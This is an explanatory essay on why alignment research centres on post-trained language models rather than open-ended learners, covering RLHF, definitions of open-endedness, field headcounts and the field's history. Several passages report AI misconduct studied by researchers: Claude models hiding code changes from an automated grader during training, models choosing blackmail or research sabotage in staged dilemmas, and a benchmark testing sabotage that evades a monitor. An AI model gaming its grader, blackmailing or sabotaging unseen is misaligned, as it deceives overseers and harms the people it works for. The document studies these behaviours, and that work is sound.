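# Why alignment research centers on language models rather than open-ended learners

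## Post-trained language models and open-ended learners

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Since about 2022, most alignment research has concerned language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and especially their post-training, which shapes a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text. Far fewer researchers work on aligning open-ended learners, systems that set their own tasks or keep producing new things with no planned end. Some researchers who build such systems think this neglect is dangerous. The focus on language models could also be sensible, since they are the systems that companies build and people use. The two kinds of system can share most of their parts, and differ mainly in when the learning stops and who picks the tasks.

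### How a language model gets its behavior

The first stage of training, pretraining, adjusts a neural network's internal numbers (its weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

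*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that alignment begins before post-training, although alignment researchers have mostly treated pretraining as a source of raw material for later stages to shape. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only what the models read about AI, and then gave them short scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The ordinary model picked the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the figure to 31%. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, at about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on the synthetic documents picked the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.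 These were small models answering two-option questions, so the effects may differ in size for a frontier model doing real work.

Some work now falls in between. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that trains a pretrained model on synthetic documents about its "model spec", a written account of how it should behave. Two models given the same fine-tuning afterward can end up with different values if their specs differ.

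The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the text now consists of requests paired with good answers, and the model learns to respond in that form. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the recipe that became standard, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million examples.

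Alignment work here consists of choosing which answers the model should imitate, and the choice has a surprisingly large effect. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started with a Claude model that took the unethical option, such as blackmail or sabotaging research, in 22% of staged dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also gave ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which the *user* faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, did just as well on the staged dilemmas and better on a broader audit of misbehavior.

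Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, replaces imitation with scoring. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those judgments. If $r(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual way to fit it assumes that

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where the left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a coin toss; a lead of two points means a preference about 88% of the time. Training then changes the language model $\pi$ to maximize

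$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model at the start of this stage, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained too hard to maximize its score will produce bad answers that score well.

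Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, and later applied it to language models. Ouyang and colleagues found that human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This stage of training is alignment work in the plainest sense, and much of the research concerns whose preferences are used and how faithfully the reward model captures them. Ouyang and colleagues' procedure fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly about 40 contractors and the researchers themselves, and they did not equate those preferences with human values. Developers have since begun to write down what they are aiming for. In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic describes at length the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models,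 and it also uses the document in training.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. A checker replaces the learned reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a verifier that tests whether a mathematical answer is correct. The model tries a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. At first, this stage used relatively little compute. By Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, took about 5% as many GPU hours as pretraining its base model. The share has been growing since. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, notes that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning. The better-known recipes don't drop it entirely. DeepSeek R1's final stage, for example, combined checkable problems with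 reward models for general preferences.

A model can fool an automated checker, though not with flattery. Anthropic (2026) reports that during some training exercises Claude hid code changes from the automated system grading its work in order to pass. When Anthropic later showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 records of those sessions and asked for a summary, the model mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. Alignment work at this stage therefore includes finding loopholes in the scoring, adding tasks that reward safe conduct, and checking that earlier gains last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements they had made through documents and fine-tuning did not fade during the reinforcement learning that followed.

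Training ends once performance levels off, and developers often release the resulting model to users unchanged. Lambert also calls RLHF a "less open-ended problem" than reinforcement learning usually is. In the standard setup, each prompt comes from a prepared dataset, and the model's answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

### What makes a system open-ended

Open-endedness has many definitions, several of them tied to biological evolution. The most widely used one in machine learning comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper. A system $S$ produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3, \dots$ of any kind, such as programs, theories or game strategies. An observer $O$ builds a statistical model, $\hat{X}_t$, from the artifacts up to time $t$ and uses it to predict a later artifact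 $X_T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how wrong that prediction is, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts meet two conditions.

*Novelty* requires that

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

If the observer's model is frozen at any time $t$, every later artifact $X_T$ is eventually followed by another artifact $X_{T'}$ that the frozen model predicts even worse.

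*Learnability* requires that

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

For any artifact $X_T$, an observer's model built from the history up to $t'$ predicts $X_T$ better than one built from the shorter history up to $t$.

Suppose a program invents a board game every week and a player tries to predict the rules of future games. The losses below are made up, and a lower loss means a better prediction.

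| Games the player has seen | Loss on game 4 | Loss on game 5 | Loss on game 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Novelty compares losses along a row. For the player who has seen only one game, game 5 is slightly easier to predict than game 4 (a loss of 4 against 5), which is allowed because game 6 is harder than either, with a loss of 8. Some later game must then have a loss above 8, and so on without end, so no finite table can prove that the condition holds. Learnability compares losses down a column, where the loss on game 6, for example, falls from 8 to 7 to 5 as the player sees more games.

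If a television showing random static replaces the program, novelty fails. All the frames come from the same distribution, and once the observer learns that the pixels are random, only noise remains. A model frozen at any moment therefore predicts the thousandth frame exactly as well as the tenth, and every row of the table is flat. A naive measure of novelty would still rate the static highly, because each frame differs from the last in its details. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels. This may supply surprises, but if earlier channels carry no information about the next one, a longer history does not improve predictions, so the columns stop falling and learnability fails.

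Both conditions depend on the observer. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as open-ended for human experts if we treat the successive strategies it produced during training as its artifacts. Those strategies kept surprising strong players, who could still study them and improve. An oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing new in them, and an average club player would eventually be unable to learn from them.

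Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the time span considered. AdA, an agent that learned from a stream of automatically selected tasks in a simulated 3D world, produced new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended. They also concede that their learnability condition is strict, because a system fails it if more history ever makes a prediction worse. They suggest a looser version that requires only that such lapses be unlikely.

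They argue that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended by this definition, because an observer who can model a fixed training dataset eventually stops being surprised. The argument is sound for pretraining, with two limits that they acknowledge. Developers retrain models on fresh data, and a model that covers enough subjects may still look open-ended to people, who cannot remember the whole dataset. The argument fits the last stage of training less well, because a model that learns by attempting problems against a checker generates its own experience, much as AlphaGo did. If AlphaGo's successive strategies count as open-ended, a long enough run of reinforcement learning on hard mathematics might count too, for as long as it produced ideas that mathematicians found both surprising and instructive, though the frozen model left at the end clearly would not.

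AlphaGo also shows that an open-ended system need not choose its own goals, since its only goal was to win at Go. A self-directed learner picks its own goals or tasks and learns from the results. Many such agents use intrinsic rewards, which come from the agent's own learning or experience rather than from success at a task set by someone else. The classic example is a curious agent, which predicts what will happen next and is rewarded when the prediction is wrong. This draws it toward what it does not yet understand. The noisy television is a problem for this design too, because static never becomes predictable and a simple curious agent may keep watching it. One remedy is to subtract an estimate of the part of the error that is due to chance. An agent that never stops learning may still not keep producing new behavior, since it may cycle through the same few strategies. The term "open-ended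 learner" covers both open-ended systems and self-directed learners, though the two only partly overlap.

### From fixed models to open-ended systems

Most real systems fall between a finished language model and a process that never ends. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the safety of open-ended AI, describes a continuum. The fixed model is at one end, and its weights stay the same from release until the developer replaces it. In its simplest form, it also starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

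If that model can keep notes, it becomes an agent with memory. Its weights are still fixed, but two identical copies can behave differently within a day because they have stored different notes. A self-evolving agent also changes its own tools, instructions or even weights as it works. An early system of a similar kind is Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft. The language model proposes tasks, and the agent writes programs to carry them out and saves the ones that work in a library of skills. Its abilities grow without any change to its weights. The boundary between agents with memory and self-evolving agents is loose, since a note in memory can have the same effect as a new instruction.

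Fully open-ended systems, which keep producing novel and learnable artifacts with no fixed stopping point, are at the far end of the continuum. Sheth and colleagues say they are not yet in wide use. The continuum orders systems by how much they keep changing and doesn't describe how they are built. Most recent work on open-ended agents has a language model at its core, but brain-like AGI, the researcher Steven Byrnes's name for a hypothetical general AI with a learning algorithm like the brain's, would not be built on one.

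### What "neglect" can mean

People who say alignment research neglects open-ended learners may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

One claim is that few people work on the safety of open-ended learners. Sheth and colleagues call research on both safety and open-endedness "under-explored", and we can check that by counting people, papers and money. Low counts alone would not show that the field is too small, because it may be the right size if such systems are far off or if work on language models will also apply to them.

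Another claim is that most existing alignment techniques, as Sheth and colleagues write, "assume a stationary model", so that developers can do the safety training once and then release the result. Parts of the training process fit this description. The penalty in RLHF, for example, ties the model to one known starting point. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that RLHF in production is rarely a single pass, since developers keep revising the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies. The methods can therefore cope with changes that developers make to a model, but it is less clear whether they can cope with a system that changes itself between those revisions.

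That uncertainty leads to the remaining claim, that nobody tests whether the methods carry over. This claim may matter most for how to spend research effort, because a shortage of specialists does little harm if alignment training does carry over. The much smaller move from chat to agents with tools already gives reason for doubt. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the training meant to make them harmless consisted of chat. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but not for models acting as agents with tools, and that gaps in the training were largely responsible for the blackmail in staged tests. Once researchers looked into the problem, a simple change reduced it substantially: they added tool descriptions to the training tasks, even though the tasks did not call for the tools. The following sections weigh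 all three claims, which bear on whether the present division of effort is a mistake.

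## How much alignment research concerns open-ended learners

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so the number who study open-ended learners can only be estimated. The most detailed estimates come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which sorts a year of public work into about 70 research agendas and estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on most of them. By these estimates, more than 500 FTEs work on the ordinary training of language models to behave well, and between 23 and 95 work on the four agendas closest to open-ended learning. The larger figure includes many people who may not consider themselves alignment researchers, and the smaller one includes some work on language models. The imbalance is still large after correcting for both, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

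### How Arb Research made its estimates

The review is the third in an annual series and covers the year to 30 November 2025. The team behind it collected every preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and every post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. They added posts about AI from the related site LessWrong, other people's lists of links, conference pages and a year of Twitter. A language model did a cautious first round of filtering and sorting, and the team went through what was left by hand. The review includes about 700 papers and posts. Ten friends of the team read the draft, and another 50 researchers were asked to check the parts they knew best.

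"Shallow" is a fair description, because the authors are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent about two hours on each entry. They used only public information and say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", the kind that someone can already write a paper about. They warn readers not to treat the omission of a paper or person as strong evidence against its relevance. One reader found three invented paper titles in the entry for AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked approaches to alignment. The links led to real papers with other names, and the entry now has the right titles.

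The FTE figures are less reliable than the lists of papers. On the review's *Methodology* page, the team explains how it found and sorted papers, but not how it estimated FTEs. Several of the ranges span a factor of ten, such as 5–50 for "control" (getting useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers). The figures look like informed guesses that give the order of magnitude at best.

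| Research agenda | Subject | Estimated FTEs | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Improving a language model's outputs, mostly through post-training | more than 500 | 18 |
| RL safety | Faults in how reinforcement-learning agents learn rewards and goals | 20–70 | 11 |
| Supervising AIs improving AIs | Overseeing AI systems that train or modify AI systems | 1–10 | 8 |
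| Tiling agents | Agents that modify themselves and keep their goals | 1–10 | 4 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | AI with a learning algorithm like the brain's | 1–5 | 6 |

None of the four small agendas is specifically about open-ended learners. RL safety concerns agents that learn by trial and error, usually on tasks that someone else has set. The work on supervising AIs that improve AIs comes closest to self-evolving agents, because it includes tools for tracking how a system's behavior drifts and benchmarks for self-modification. Research on tiling agents is largely theoretical. The review names only one person working on it, Abram Demski, and only one working on brain-like AGI, Steven Byrnes. The team thanks Byrnes for his help, so the estimate of 1–5 for brain-like AGI is probably one of the more reliable ones.

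No agenda in the review has "open-ended" or "open-endedness" in its name. The word appears in the title of one listed paper, *Artificial Hivemind*, which is about how similar language models are. The way the team searched may explain part of this. A paper on agents that keep learning would get in only if it used one of the three search phrases, came from one of the 120 researchers, or was noticed by chance. The review's lists omit at least one relevant paper, Sheth and colleagues' work on the safety of open-ended AI, which first appeared in February 2025, well within the period. Still, the review has separate entries for agendas as small as 3 FTEs (Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning agents) and 4 FTEs (comparisons of human and machine learning). If even five people had spent the year publishing on the safety of open-ended systems under that name, they would have had a good chance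 of getting an entry.

These figures are a year old. No new edition of the annual review had come out by early December 2026, though the 2025 edition did not appear until 17 December, and the team has considered replacing the annual review with one that it updates continuously. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. If every part grew at that rate, the proportions would be about the same, but some parts may have grown faster.

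### Why the ratio is rough

Taken at face value, the table's figures imply that iterative alignment has 5 to 22 times as many FTEs as the four small agendas combined, and more if its true figure is well above 500. RL safety accounts for most of the combined FTEs. The other three agendas have 3–25 FTEs between them, so iterative alignment has at least 20 times as many as those three.

It is unclear how much of RL safety belongs in the comparison. One of the 11 works listed there, *The Invisible Leash*, is about the limits of training language models on problems that a program can check. Another, which the review also lists under iterative alignment, is about making undesirable outputs from language models less likely. But the category also includes Byrnes's critique of *The Era of Experience*, an essay in favor of AI that learns mainly from its own interactions with the world. That critique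 is directly about self-directed learning. Some of the 20–70 FTEs should therefore count toward language models and some toward open-ended learners.

The small categories also overlap. A post on keeping a system aligned while it repeatedly improves itself appears under both tiling agents and the supervision of AIs that improve AIs. Byrnes appears under both RL safety and brain-like AGI. The team notes that "people and work can appear in multiple nodes" of its classification. Adding up the categories therefore counts some people twice, so the true total for the four is probably lower than the sum of their ranges.

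The figure of 500 has a different weakness because it covers the post-training teams at most of the large AI companies, and post-training makes a model more useful as well as better behaved. Arb Research qualifies the figure with the words "in some sense." Someone who improves a model's answers about spreadsheets is helping it do what users intend, which is alignment by the usual definition. But that person is probably not studying whether the model would deceive its developers, and the work would tell us little about how to align a system that chooses its own tasks.

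Estimates of the field's size depend heavily on who is counted. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), by Stephen McAleese, a software engineer and one of the review's nine authors, puts all of technical AI safety at about 600 FTEs, up from about 300 in 2022. The review's own figures add up to far more, with 500 FTEs for iterative alignment and more than 1,100 for the other agendas, even using the low ends of its estimates for those. The two sets of figures are compatible only if the review counts many people under several agendas or McAleese leaves out most of the companies' post-training staff, both of which are likely.

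McAleese also divides the field by topic. The largest categories are miscellaneous technical research, language-model safety, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The miscellaneous category is mostly empirical work that is not purely about language models, such as research on robustness and on supervising AI at tasks that people cannot easily check. This category is much broader than research on open-ended learners, so the breakdown doesn't give a better estimate of how much research concerns them.

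Counting publications instead of people reverses the result. The review lists 18 papers and posts for iterative alignment during and after pretraining, and 29 for the four small agendas. The difference reflects publishing habits more than effort, since a researcher with an unusual agenda may write several forum posts a year while a company's post-training team releases a model. The lists are also only samples, headed "some outputs".

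The comparison also leaves out most other research on language models. Besides red-teaming, the review lists at least 100 FTEs each for testing models' capabilities and for building safeguards such as filters that block harmful requests, and 100–200 for working out the internal mechanisms of neural networks, mostly language models. Some people are surely counted more than once. But even if we exclude the 500 FTEs for post-training as ordinary product development, research on language models would still have many more people than the four small agendas, unless the red-teamers, testers and builders of safeguards are largely the same people. The direction of the imbalance is about as certain as anything in the review, but we can't tell from these estimates whether the factor is 5 or 50.

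### What the large safety teams plan to study

Published agendas are a useful check on the headcounts, because they reflect what an organization thinks is worth doing next.

Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that AI development will continue within the current paradigm. The company calls the approach "exploratory" and expects it "to evolve in tandem with the AI ecosystem". This allows for work on other kinds of system, but only once the ecosystem has begun to change. Waiting would be a reasonable way to avoid wasted work if the change were slow, but a fast change would leave little time to catch up.

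Google DeepMind's safety teams work on subjects such as oversight, interpretability and loss of control. Arb Research lists seven of these teams and 14 of the company's works, and none of the team names or titles refers to open-endedness or continual learning. The closest work is MONA, a reinforcement learning method that discourages an agent from exploiting its reward through multi-step plans. Names and titles are weak evidence, since a team called "Loss of Control" could well study self-modifying systems. The company does have people who know the subject, since it published Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness and their argument that superhuman AI will need it.

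Anthropic has published several statements of its priorities, including research directions recommended by its Alignment Science team. Its teams work on evaluations, interpretability, control and character training, among other subjects. The listed works include *Agentic Misalignment*, which studies language models that act against the interests of the company using them, and *SHADE-Arena*, which tests whether agents can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. Both concern models that act over many steps, which places them further along the continuum toward open-ended learners than a chatbot, but the models don't continue training while they act. Arb Research lists no public alignment agenda for OpenAI, only one employee's personal views.

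The UK government's AI Security Institute has an agenda that depends less on language models. Arb Research lists it under "asymptotic guarantees", with 5–10 full-time equivalent staff. The institute aims to prove that a safety procedure would produce the desired behavior in the limit, given good enough human data, enough training time and a large enough network. Part of this work concerns debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. The network would not have to be a language model, so a successful proof might also cover other learners. But the training process would have to approach a limit, and it is not obvious what that limit would be for a system whose tasks keep changing.

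*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers the field more broadly and organizes research by stage, from assessing risks to specifying, building and verifying a system. Work on systems that keep learning could belong at any stage, so the outline does not show how much of it there should be. Verification, described as "assessing if the system works as specified", may be harder for these systems because they may need checking again as they learn.

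### Byrnes's estimate of what researchers expect

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes estimates that "probably >95%" of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on "a smooth, continuous path" to artificial superintelligence. This is an estimate of what people believe, not of how many projects study open-ended learners.

The 95% figure is a guess, and Byrnes supports it only informally. He names organizations where he thinks nearly everyone belongs to the group, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the governments' AI safety institutes. He also opened the Alignment Forum at random and scrolled through 20 posts before he found one that neither concerned today's language models nor assumed that they would scale to superintelligence. This is weak evidence for a figure that high, because he counted posts rather than people, and because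 even if one post in ten were about something else, a reader would see 20 in a row about language models around 12% of the time.

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from brain-like AGI, not from language models, so he has a stake in claiming that nearly everyone else is studying the wrong kind of AI, though he may still be right about what his colleagues think. He grants that many of them would readily agree, if asked, that AI might change in important ways before superintelligence, but he complains that they then answer every other question as if it would not. Arb Research similarly summarizes the rationale for iterative alignment as a string of assumptions, starting with the ideas that language models "might scale to AGI" and that "things are generally smooth".

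The estimate is also a poor measure of how many people are preparing for open-ended learners that are language models which keep changing. Byrnes uses "LLM" broadly, to include models with further training, tools and surrounding software. The 95% would therefore include a researcher who studied language-model agents that rewrite their own instructions and expected such agents to become superintelligent. The estimate is more useful for judging how many people are preparing for a different learning algorithm.

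### Which claims of neglect the counts support

The counts support the claim that few people work on the safety of open-ended learners. Even with generous assumptions about RL safety, the four most closely related agendas have fewer than 100 FTEs, and the three that deal with self-modification or a different learning algorithm have at most 25. The counts do not show that this is too few.

Headcounts are much weaker evidence about whether existing methods assume a model that has stopped changing, since five hundred people could all be working on methods that cope well with continual learning. The review's description of iterative alignment as "nudging base models by optimising their output" doesn't suggest that they are, but only the methods themselves can settle the question.

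Some work does address whether alignment methods carry over, so it isn't literally true that nobody tests this. The review includes a report on measuring goal drift in language-model agents, a paper called *AgentBreeder* on the safety of multi-agent systems that improve themselves, and an essay arguing that giving models memory will change how to align them. It also includes an agenda called "high-actuation spaces", with 1–10 FTEs, which starts from the premise that today's tools for reading and steering a model's internals would fail on a different kind of computing substrate. Only the last of these has its own agenda. The review lists the goal drift report under tests of capabilities, *AgentBreeder* under tools for aligning multiple AIs, and the memory essay under formal theories of AI behavior. Nobody has estimated how many people do this kind of work, and adding up the small agendas would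 miss most of it.

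## How alignment research came to center on language models

At first, safety researchers mostly thought about agents that learn by trial and error and act in a physical or simulated world. In some ways, such agents are closer to open-ended learners than chatbots are. The field shifted to language models within a few years, partly because researchers argued for studying the methods already in use. Capable models, jobs and a very successful product probably mattered more.

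### Cleaning robots and gridworlds

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster (a harmful side effect), disable its own vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess (reward hacking), or try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration). The other two problems were how to oversee a system when good feedback is hard to get, and how to make it behave well in surroundings unlike those it trained in.

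Safe exploration concerns the harm an agent does while learning. Developers of a model with fixed weights can confine most of that risk to training, but an agent that keeps learning still poses it in use. Designers of self-directed learners often use empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's choices can affect its own future situation, as an intrinsic reward. This can lead an agent to avoid walls and pick up keys. To limit side effects, Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing empowerment instead, so that a robot would not put itself in a position to do damage. They noted that the measure was a poor fit, because a button that cuts off power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment.

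*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned problems like these into small tests. Each world is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, and an agent has up to 100 steps to finish its task. The agent sees a reward, but the researchers grade it with a separate, hidden score. In one world, a box blocks the agent's path to a goal. The reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, while the hidden score subtracts 5 points for leaving the box stuck against a wall and 10 for leaving it in a corner. Two learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect the visible reward and did badly on the hidden score. The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm had a way to infer what the reward left out. Another of the eight problems concerned agents that can modify themselves.

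This line of work continued after large language models arrived. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended the vase problem beyond small grids, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) studied how an agent's actions affect tasks it might get later. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide published almost a year after GPT-3, still explained AI safety through the cleaning robot and the gridworlds. Most of these agents were not open-ended, since someone else set the task and the episode soon ended. But researchers who studied them had to think about learning on the job and self-modification, which researchers studying a fixed model can mostly ignore.

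### The case for prosaic alignment

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, published the central argument for prosaic alignment, research that assumes people will build powerful AI with methods much like today's. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AI that can match human behavior and is built without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works.

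He assumed only that this was a real possibility, and put the chance above 10%. Learning algorithms with enough data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that relied on understanding how to think, and he knew of no convincing argument that they would fall short. He then argued that nobody knew how to align such a system. For example, an automated company that used reinforcement learning to maximize profit might sell cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate governments and extort people. Its shareholders could not train it on what they really wanted, only on what they could easily measure.

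Christiano also thought that building prosaic AGI would teach alignment researchers little that they needed to know. Having the system might make them several times more efficient, but it would not show them how to proceed if they had no idea before, so they might as well start. Even if the right approach depended on some unknown detail of the design, he argued, researchers could work on the most likely design. If that design has probability $p$, knowing the detail in advance would speed up their work by a factor of at most $1/p$, or four if $p$ is 25%. This limit is much less reassuring for brain-like AGI, unless someone can name a candidate algorithm with a decent chance of being right.

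He gave several reasons why the work would be useful even if new methods later replaced the known ones. Whatever AI people eventually built would probably share techniques with prosaic AGI and therefore have some of the same problems. He also argued that researchers make more progress when they have a concrete system to think about, even if they are sure that at least one big idea is still missing. Finally, alignment research is most valuable if powerful AI comes soon, which is also when that AI is most likely to be prosaic. He guessed that an hour of work was about ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years as otherwise.

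A made-up example shows how much this last reason can matter. Suppose powerful AI has a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years, and a 50% chance of being prosaic if it does but only a 5% chance if it arrives later. The overall chance of prosaic AGI is then 14%. If alignment work counts ten times as much in the early cases as in the later ones, prosaic AGI accounts for 37% of the total value of alignment research.

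Christiano was arguing against two camps. One held that nobody could do meaningful work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. He answered that if prosaic AGI was plausible, researchers might already know what it would look like. The other camp, mainly researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that the field first needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. If this one had none, strong evidence of that would be valuable, because AI researchers would probably want to see it before changing course.

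Christiano's argument was a reason to study whichever known methods looked most likely to lead to powerful AI. He expected prosaic AGI to come from reinforcement learning, so in 2016 the argument supported work on game-playing agents and robots at least as well as work on language models. Views about which methods were most likely to lead to powerful AI soon changed.

### From Atari games to ChatGPT

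Christiano (2023) recounts in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* how RLHF reached language models. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered using an algorithm to imitate human feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. The first project, on simulated robots and Atari games, went surprisingly well. Christiano wanted to move straight to language models and tried a prototype in mid-2017 with an older type of neural network, but the results did not justify scaling it up.

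Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, was even more convinced that language was the right place to study alignment. His team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, while colleagues were building GPT-2. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. A group under Ryan Lowe continued the work, which led to InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike, first author of the gridworlds paper, succeeded him.

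In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Richard Ngo (2026) recalls that when he joined DeepMind's safety team in 2018, a separate team devoted to AGI was training agents to control avatars in simulations. For a time that team was developing a huge game world called Gaia, in which agents would hunt and eat each other. The team hoped this would repeat some of what evolution had done to produce intelligence. The project was similar to open-ended learning, but Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. As he remembers it, the only people at DeepMind working on language in 2018 and 2019 also used game-like environments, where they trained avatars to follow instructions.

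Irving's arrival changed DeepMind's direction. He argued that text already contains what people have learned from living in the world, so a model might not need a body or a simulation. In 2020 he and a colleague began work on Gopher, the company's first large language model, and he later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Ngo, it used techniques from InstructGPT and much of the code from WebGPT, a system that let GPT models browse the internet. Some alignment researchers had worked on WebGPT because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest.

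### Why the field moved

By July 2026 alignment research had shifted almost entirely to language models. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026) summarizes a meeting of nearly 200 researchers and officials at which almost every technical talk concerned language models or agents built on them. Andreas Krause of ETH Zürich came closest to continual learning, with a method that updates a model's weights using users' corrections.

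Christiano's essay gave researchers a reason to work on existing systems, and Ngo treats Christiano's writing as the main intellectual influence on the change. But the essay was six years old when ChatGPT came out, so it cannot explain why the change happened when it did.

The arrival of capable models fits the timing much better. Irving told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby that OpenAI's researchers had struggled to make language models follow instructions, and had decided to make the models stronger. In its first paper, as quoted by Ngo, Anthropic described the lack of highly capable, general-purpose AI as a past excuse for not tackling alignment directly, and said that large language models had removed that excuse. Christiano's experience also suggests that some research has to wait for good enough systems. In the comments on his 2023 post, he admitted that he had expected debate and similar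 methods to start working with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and had been wrong by a factor of about 100. Someone who studied the safety of open-ended learners too early could make the same mistake.

Jobs clearly mattered, though it is harder to tell how much. In a podcast interview, Filan (2021) introduced Christiano as a former head of OpenAI's language-model alignment team, and most of the other people in this history also worked at at least one of the three leading companies. People may have joined because they already thought language models were important, so employment could be a result of the shift to language models as well as a cause. Ngo says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

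There is also some evidence that staying away from language models made it harder to keep a research group going. In a reply to Ngo, Jan Kulveit writes that in early 2023 his research group in Prague noticed several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thinking. The group published none of them and kept working on its theory of agents made up of other agents. It then had trouble raising money and keeping staff, though its funding has improved in 2026. Kulveit argues that researchers get almost no credit for what they decide not to do.

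Product needs probably explain much of the field's size. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had doubted that Sparrow's training would work, but concluded afterward that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing capable models, wrote in answer to Ngo that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. A company will pay people to fix those faults whether or not it worries about transformative AI, and this must account for many of the more than 500 full-time equivalents that Arb Research counts in ordinary post-training. No open-ended learner has had a comparable number of paying customers, so there has been less commercial demand to fix such systems' behavior.

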